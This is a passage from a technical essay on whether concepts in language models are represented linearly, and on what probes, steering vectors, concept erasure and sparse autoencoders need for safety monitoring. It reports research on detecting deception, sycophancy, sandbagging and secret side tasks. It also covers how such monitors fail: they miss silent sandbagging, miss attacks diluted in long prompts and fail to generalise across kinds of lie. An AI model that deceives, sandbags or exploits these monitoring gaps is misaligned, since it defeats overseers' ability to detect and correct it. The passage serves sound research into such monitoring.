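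This is weak evidence against linearity, because the prediction also requires that the steering vector points along the concept's direction, that the dictionary contains that direction under the right label, and that the autoencoder can decompose a steering vector. All three are doubtful. A steering vector trained by gradient descent is whatever vector changes the output most, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. A steering vector computed as an average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, which would explain the formatting entries. Standard autoencoders also allow only positive strengths, but some features decrease in a difference between activations.

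Such a complete failure is also weak evidence of nonlinear codes. Many concepts have directions that work in probes and edits, so a test that finds almost none among 950 concepts probably has a flaw of its own. To locate the flaw, a researcher could run the autoencoder on ordinary texts about legal contracts. If the right dictionary entry is active on those texts but missing from the steering vector's decomposition, the vector or the decomposition is at fault. If no entry is active but a linear probe recognises the concept in new texts, the dictionary lacks an entry for it. The result would cast doubt on linearity only if well-trained linear probes also failed and a nonlinear probe succeeded.

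Shukla's result counts most clearly against treating a steering vector's success as evidence that the vector is the model's representation of the concept. Researchers cannot learn how a model stores a concept just by inspecting the vector that best controls it.

### A failure that would count

A decisive test has to show that the concept was available at the chosen place and that the search for a vector was good enough. To test grammatical number, for example, a researcher first checks that the model uses the concept, choosing "is" after "The key on the table" and "are" after "The keys on the table" in many such sentences. The researcher then replaces the whole activation at "key", in one middle layer, with the activation at "keys". If the verb changes, the activation at that place carries number in a form that later layers can use. If it doesn't, the information may already have moved to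 other tokens, and a steering failure there would be little evidence against linear representation.

Replacing one activation with another is the same as adding their difference:

h(source) = h(base) + [h(source) − h(base)]

Whenever the swap works on an input, some added vector works on that input too, so only the claim that one fixed vector works across inputs can fail. To test it, the researcher trains a single vector to turn singular into plural on many sentences, over a range of strengths, and then tries it on new sentences. The researcher also has to list concepts that can vary independently of number, such as tense and language, and decide in advance how much the vector may change them.

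Suppose the swap changes the verb in 95 per cent of new sentences, but the best fixed vector changes it in only 60 per cent before it starts to change the tense. If the same training procedure finds good vectors for other concepts at the same place, a weak search is an unlikely explanation. The result would then refute the claim that one direction controls number there. Swapping only a few dimensions might still work, as it does for weekdays, where no single vector can turn every day into the next.

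The researcher must also check what the swap transfers. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace in three language models that seemed to encode whether a piece of arithmetic was true, since changing it could turn wrong predictions into right ones. On new examples, a probe of this subspace identified the model's prediction perfectly but did no better than chance at identifying the truth. A swap close to the output may likewise transfer the model's answer instead of the concept behind it. The test must therefore use inputs on which the concept and the model's answer differ, or make the swap at a point in the network before the model has computed the answer.

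Among these steering studies, Nadaf's comes closest to this test because it includes such swaps, called activation patching. Patching fully restored performance on easy tasks at certain layers but restored none on hard tasks at any layer. A swap that works where steering fails would count against linearity, but neither group shows this, because swaps fail on the hard tasks and steering works well on most of the easy ones. Nadaf also used averaged vectors, so even if steering had failed at a layer where patching worked, a trained vector might have succeeded.

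## Which alignment tools need which version

Safety researchers use probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to monitor and correct models, and they often cite the linear representation hypothesis as the reason these tools should work. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list almost 40 papers that assume linearity to justify a method, but only 11 that offer supporting examples. They warn that such a justification may not carry over to another layer or another definition of the feature. It may not carry over to another tool either, because each tool needs a different claim:

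| Tool | Weakest claim it needs | Finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth or deception probe | A linear function reads the property on the inputs the monitor will meet | The best linear probe fails on those inputs |
| Trait vector | One vector both measures the trait and changes it | The vector tracks the trait but doesn't change it, or the reverse |
| Linear concept erasure | None for the guarantee itself; to remove the concept from the model, later layers must read it only linearly | After erasure, the model still uses the concept |
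| Sparse autoencoder | Features add and, in the standard form, have one dimension each | Two features together don't give the sum of their vectors, or a vector changes meaning as it grows |
| Cosine similarity | A justified inner product | A change of coordinates alters the cosine but not the model's outputs |
| Search for a causal subspace | The concept occupies a linear subspace of any dimension | Only a nonlinear map allows the swap, on new inputs and not in random networks |

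No tool in the table needs the strong version of the hypothesis, so a tool can work even if that version is false. For example, the circular representation of weekdays refutes the claim that every concept has one dimension, but a linear probe can still recognise Mondays perfectly. A tool can also fail even if the strong version is true, because a truth probe trained on unsuitable examples may find a different direction from the one the model uses to represent truth.

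### Probes for truth and deception

To build a deception probe, a researcher trains a linear classifier on activations from honest and dishonest answers. A developer then runs it while the model is in use and flags answers that score above a threshold. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The direction the probe finds only has to correlate with lying on the inputs the probe is used on, even if the model doesn't use that direction.

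Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found early evidence of a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons could classify statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The training data included both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true for one kind was opposite to that for the other, so a probe trained on only one kind could learn something other than truth.

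Truth probes are less dependable on unfamiliar text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, reordered clauses, negation or translation, and measured how improbable each version was under the model. On the original statements, linear and nonlinear probes of Llama-3.1-8B both had an AUROC of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. As the text became more improbable, the AUROC of both probes fell at nearly the same rate, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46.

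Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on the altered text, so the decline came from the activations, not from the probes failing to transfer. The decline also appeared on questions the model had answered correctly. A truth probe can therefore fail on unusual text for reasons unrelated to linearity, and a nonlinear probe would not help.

A probe may also detect text that gives a behaviour away rather than the behaviour itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tests probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When the researchers removed such text, such as instructions or written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text.

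*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one collection of lies could detect others. The test lies included denying being an AI, keeping a user's gender secret, and claiming not to know hazardous information. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.47 and quadratic probes 0.42. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, the linear probe scored about 0.14, so reversing its predictions would have made it a fairly good detector.

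Yet linear probes trained separately on each kind of lie averaged 0.93. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The question alone doesn't explain the high average, because a probe that used the same question but was trained on the original collection averaged only 0.41. So a linear probe can detect each kind of lie, but Moustafa and colleagues did not find one direction that works for all of them.

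Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe in hindsight for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

Asking the model a follow-up question before applying a linear probe makes the probe's result harder to interpret. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) calls one family of these methods "prompted probing". The extra prompt lets the model do further nonlinear computation before the probe reads its activations. A linear probe that succeeds after the question is a useful monitor, but its success doesn't show that the concept was linearly readable from the activations of the original answer.

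### Linear and nonlinear monitors compared

If models encoded deception in an essentially nonlinear way, nonlinear probes should outperform linear ones on the same activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 150,000 labelled conversations, then tested whether the probes could detect an agent secretly working on a side task. On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the linear probes scored 0.89, small neural networks 0.94, and two larger designs 0.98.

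The linear probes and the small networks use the same activations, so the 0.05 gap between them is the fairest measure of what nonlinearity adds. The larger designs also use many more tokens and combine layers, which may explain the rest of their advantage. On false statements about politically sensitive topics, all four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

Google DeepMind's comparison shows how easily one can mistake another difference for nonlinearity. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their tests included prompts of around 900,000 tokens with a short attack hidden among computer code:

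| Probe | Overall test error | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.63% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

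The overall error gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The first linear probe missed nearly every attack in the long prompts because it averaged a few suspicious tokens with hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. Using the highest moving average instead fixed this and kept the readings just as linear, but it caused many false alarms. The plain attention probe, which is nonlinear, still missed 88 per cent of these attacks. The short prompts better show how much the more flexible probes gain, which is about five percentage points.

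*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a much larger gap. An attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 32 per cent for a linear probe and 28 per cent for an attention probe trained on random labels. In its basic form, an attention probe computes

score = a₁(v · h₁) + a₂(v · h₂) + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at successive tokens, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on come from a softmax of q · h₁, q · h₂ and so on. The vectors v and q are the same for every token. Each reading v · h is linear, and only the choice of which tokens to count is not. The gap could therefore mean that the answer is linearly readable at a few tokens whose positions vary, so it is weak evidence for a nonlinear code.

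More flexible ways of reading a model's activations can still be worth the extra compute. In a 2025 post on detecting jailbreaks, Anthropic reported that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2 per cent the size of the monitored model, while retraining the monitored model's final layers beat classifiers a quarter of that model's size. But retrained layers can compute new information as well as read what the model already represents. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2026) offers a more gradual comparison, using polynomial classifiers that start with a linear probe and add products of two or more coordinates only when an input is hard to judge. A developer can then see how much each additional degree improves detection.

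### Vectors for character traits

A trait vector is both a steering vector and a probe for a trait such as sycophancy. Its dot product with an activation measures the trait. It therefore needs both linear reading and linear intervention. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found linear representations of six such properties, including sycophancy, pessimism and refusal, in Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

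A vector that detects a trait accurately may still be poor at changing it. Marks and Tegmark compared two truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B, one from logistic regression and one from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Both classified statements about Spanish words with similar accuracy. They then added each direction to the activations for false statements. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, the difference direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33. When they shifted true statements toward false, the scores were 0.97 and 0.52.

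Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression tilts its direction away from other features that overlap with truth. This makes readings more accurate but makes the direction worse for steering. The size of the problem varies by model. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the average difference scored 0.81 and 0.95, while the logistic direction scored 0.61 and 1.00.

The reading also can't confirm that an adjustment worked, because subtracting any vector lowers the reading along it. A developer who subtracts a sycophancy vector will see a lower sycophancy score even if the model is just as sycophantic as before, so the developer has to check the model's answers.

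A monitor that reports *how* sycophantic a model is also needs the trait to grow in proportion to the vector's length, and lengths are hard to compare across studies. Yao and colleagues point out that one common steering method equalises vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, even though activations are longer in later layers. Another method leaves the lengths unchanged. A steering strength of 2 can therefore mean quite different things depending on the method and layer.

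### Removing a concept

Concept erasure changes activations so that nobody can read a chosen concept from them. For example, a developer might remove gender from a model that screens job applications. One method trains a linear probe, removes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights, and repeats this with new probes. Another method, LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023), makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept.

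Equal averages give a strict guarantee. Let μ be the shared average, and let y be the label, such as male or female. For every linear probe and every convex loss, including squared error and the loss used in logistic regression,

E[ loss(w · h + b, y) ] ≥ E[ loss(w · μ + b, y) ]

This follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, which here is the loss of a probe that always gives the same output. So no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. The proof doesn't depend on how the model represents gender. For a concept with two values, removing one dimension is enough.

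A nonlinear probe may still recover a concept completely after linear erasure. In the simplified account of the Othello network, for example, black and white discs have the same average activation, so linear erasure of disc colour would change nothing. A probe that multiplies "mine" by the player's turn would still identify every colour, and the network's own feed-forward blocks could do the same. To conclude that a model can no longer use an erased concept, a researcher has to show that the model's later layers use the concept only linearly, which is a much stronger claim than the guarantee that no linear probe can recover it.

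The guarantee also covers only the loss, not the error rate, so a linear threshold can sometimes still beat chance, like the line that gets three of the four Othello combinations right. And it may not hold on other texts, because the averages are equal only on the data the researcher used to compute them.

Moustafa and colleagues applied the first method, repeated projection, to deception. On the task where a model denies being an AI, the projections lowered the AUROC of linear probes from 0.84 to 0.82 in the deeper of two layers and from 0.76 to 0.74 in the shallower one. They conclude that the signal is partly spread over many directions. Linear probes still found the signal, so the result doesn't require a nonlinear code. It shows that removing the directions found using one collection of lies can leave a detector of other lies nearly as effective.

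### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few dictionary vectors, and its training penalises the squared reconstruction error. It needs features to combine by addition, and in its standard form it gives each feature a single direction. An onion code meets the addition requirement but would still mislead a researcher. The autoencoder could represent the same token in first and third position as one dictionary entry at two strengths, and the researcher would mistake the difference in position for a difference in importance.

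Features with more than one dimension are less of a problem, but an autoencoder splits them among many dictionary vectors, as it did with the weekdays. Ten vectors evenly spaced around a circle, with only one active at a time, leave 3 per cent of the feature's variance unexplained, and 20 leave 0.8 per cent. The number of vectors needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten vectors put every point of a circle within 18 degrees of one of them, but a sphere in three dimensions needs at least 41. A researcher who counts dictionary entries would also count one circular feature as ten.

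Another part of the unexplained activation may come from rare features. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features that included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections, probably at least a hundred per neighbourhood. Olah infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features, which would be more than a billion, and that the rarest, which he compares to dark matter, may be impossible to find with current methods.

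A large remainder is therefore not evidence against linearity on its own, because rare features that have linear directions would also produce one. To find out what the remainder contains, a researcher can train probes on h − ĥ. If a linear probe can decode a concept from it, the dictionary is missing a direction. If only a nonlinear probe can, and it passes the usual controls, the concept may have a nonlinear code. The size of the remainder also depends on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that the training loss uses ordinary Euclidean length. Stretching a coordinate tenfold would make errors along it count a hundred times as much, and training could produce a different dictionary.

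A sparse autoencoder has not proved better than raw activations for detecting deception. Moustafa and colleagues compared the two in Gemma-2-27B, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features. Linear probes trained on one collection of lies and tested on others averaged 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on feature activations. Probes trained on each test set separately averaged 0.77 on both, so the autoencoder kept the relevant information but didn't make it easier to find.

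A monitor that uses a single dictionary entry for deception might also miss most deceptive texts, even if the entry is active only on deceptive ones. A reliable monitor needs an entry that is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. Anthropic's notes say that researchers find the first property harder to check than the second. The notes' tests also showed signs that several entries each cover part of a broad topic, so any one of them would miss the rest.

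A newer tool drops the assumption that activations are sums. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. Such a system could in principle describe a concept stored in any form. But the describing model is very flexible, so, like a nonlinear probe, it may compute things that the original network never did.

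### Comparing concepts by cosine

Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine, u · v divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine near 1 between the vectors for sycophancy and deception might suggest that the two are related in the model. This comparison requires a justified choice of inner product, because training doesn't determine some of the angles between vectors. It doesn't require the concepts to be represented linearly, because researchers can average a model's activations for any two concepts and compute the cosine between the averages.

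A shared component can dominate the cosine between two trait vectors. Suppose each vector has a component of length 1 specific to its trait and both have the same component of length 3, perhaps because both came from multiple-choice questions. If all these components are at right angles, the cosine is 9/10, even though the traits have nothing in common. Under an inner product that gives the shared direction a hundredth of the weight, the cosine is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. Both values are correct, and which one to use depends on the question being asked.

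Low cosine similarity is also ambiguous. When different kinds of prompt give dissimilar vectors for one behaviour, the model may represent that behaviour in several ways, or the prompts may have added different irrelevant components to the vectors.

Some comparisons don't depend on an inner product. One is canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear functions of two sets of activations that correlate as strongly as possible. Yao and colleagues warn that a preparatory step can remove this advantage. SVCCA, a popular variant, first discards the directions in which activations vary least, and those directions depend on the coordinates. A more direct way to compare two trait vectors is to steer with one and measure the other trait in the model's answers.

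### Searching for causal subspaces

Interchange interventions with a learned rotation can swap a subspace of the activation with any number of dimensions, so they can handle concepts represented as circles. They fail on codes that store values by magnitude, as happened with the small recurrent networks. Allowing any nonlinear map would avoid such failures, but only because it can make almost any explanation fit.

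An invertible change of coordinates maps any subspace to another of the same dimension, so the claim that a concept has a subspace doesn't require an inner product. The usual search for that subspace does require one, because it uses a rotation, which always splits the activation into orthogonal parts. As a result, the search can miss a concept that is represented linearly.

Suppose a two-dimensional activation starts at (0, 0), and (1, 0) is added if the subject is a woman and (1, 2) if the text is French. A French text about a man then has the activation (1, 2), and an English text about a woman has (1, 0). Swapping the English text's gender into the French text should give (2, 2), the activation for a French text about a woman. The obvious way to do this is to replace the French text's first coordinate with the English text's, but both are 1, so the activation stays at (1, 2).

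No other single direction works with a rotation either, because the required change lies along (1, 0). The swap succeeds if the researcher reads gender with one vector, (1, −0.5), and writes it with another, (1, 0). The reading vector gives 0 for the man and 1 for the woman, whatever the language, and adding the difference times (1, 0) gives (2, 2). In a space with thousands of dimensions, most concepts overlap much less than these two, so the error is usually smaller. But where two concepts overlap strongly, a search may fail only because the method required their directions to be at right angles.
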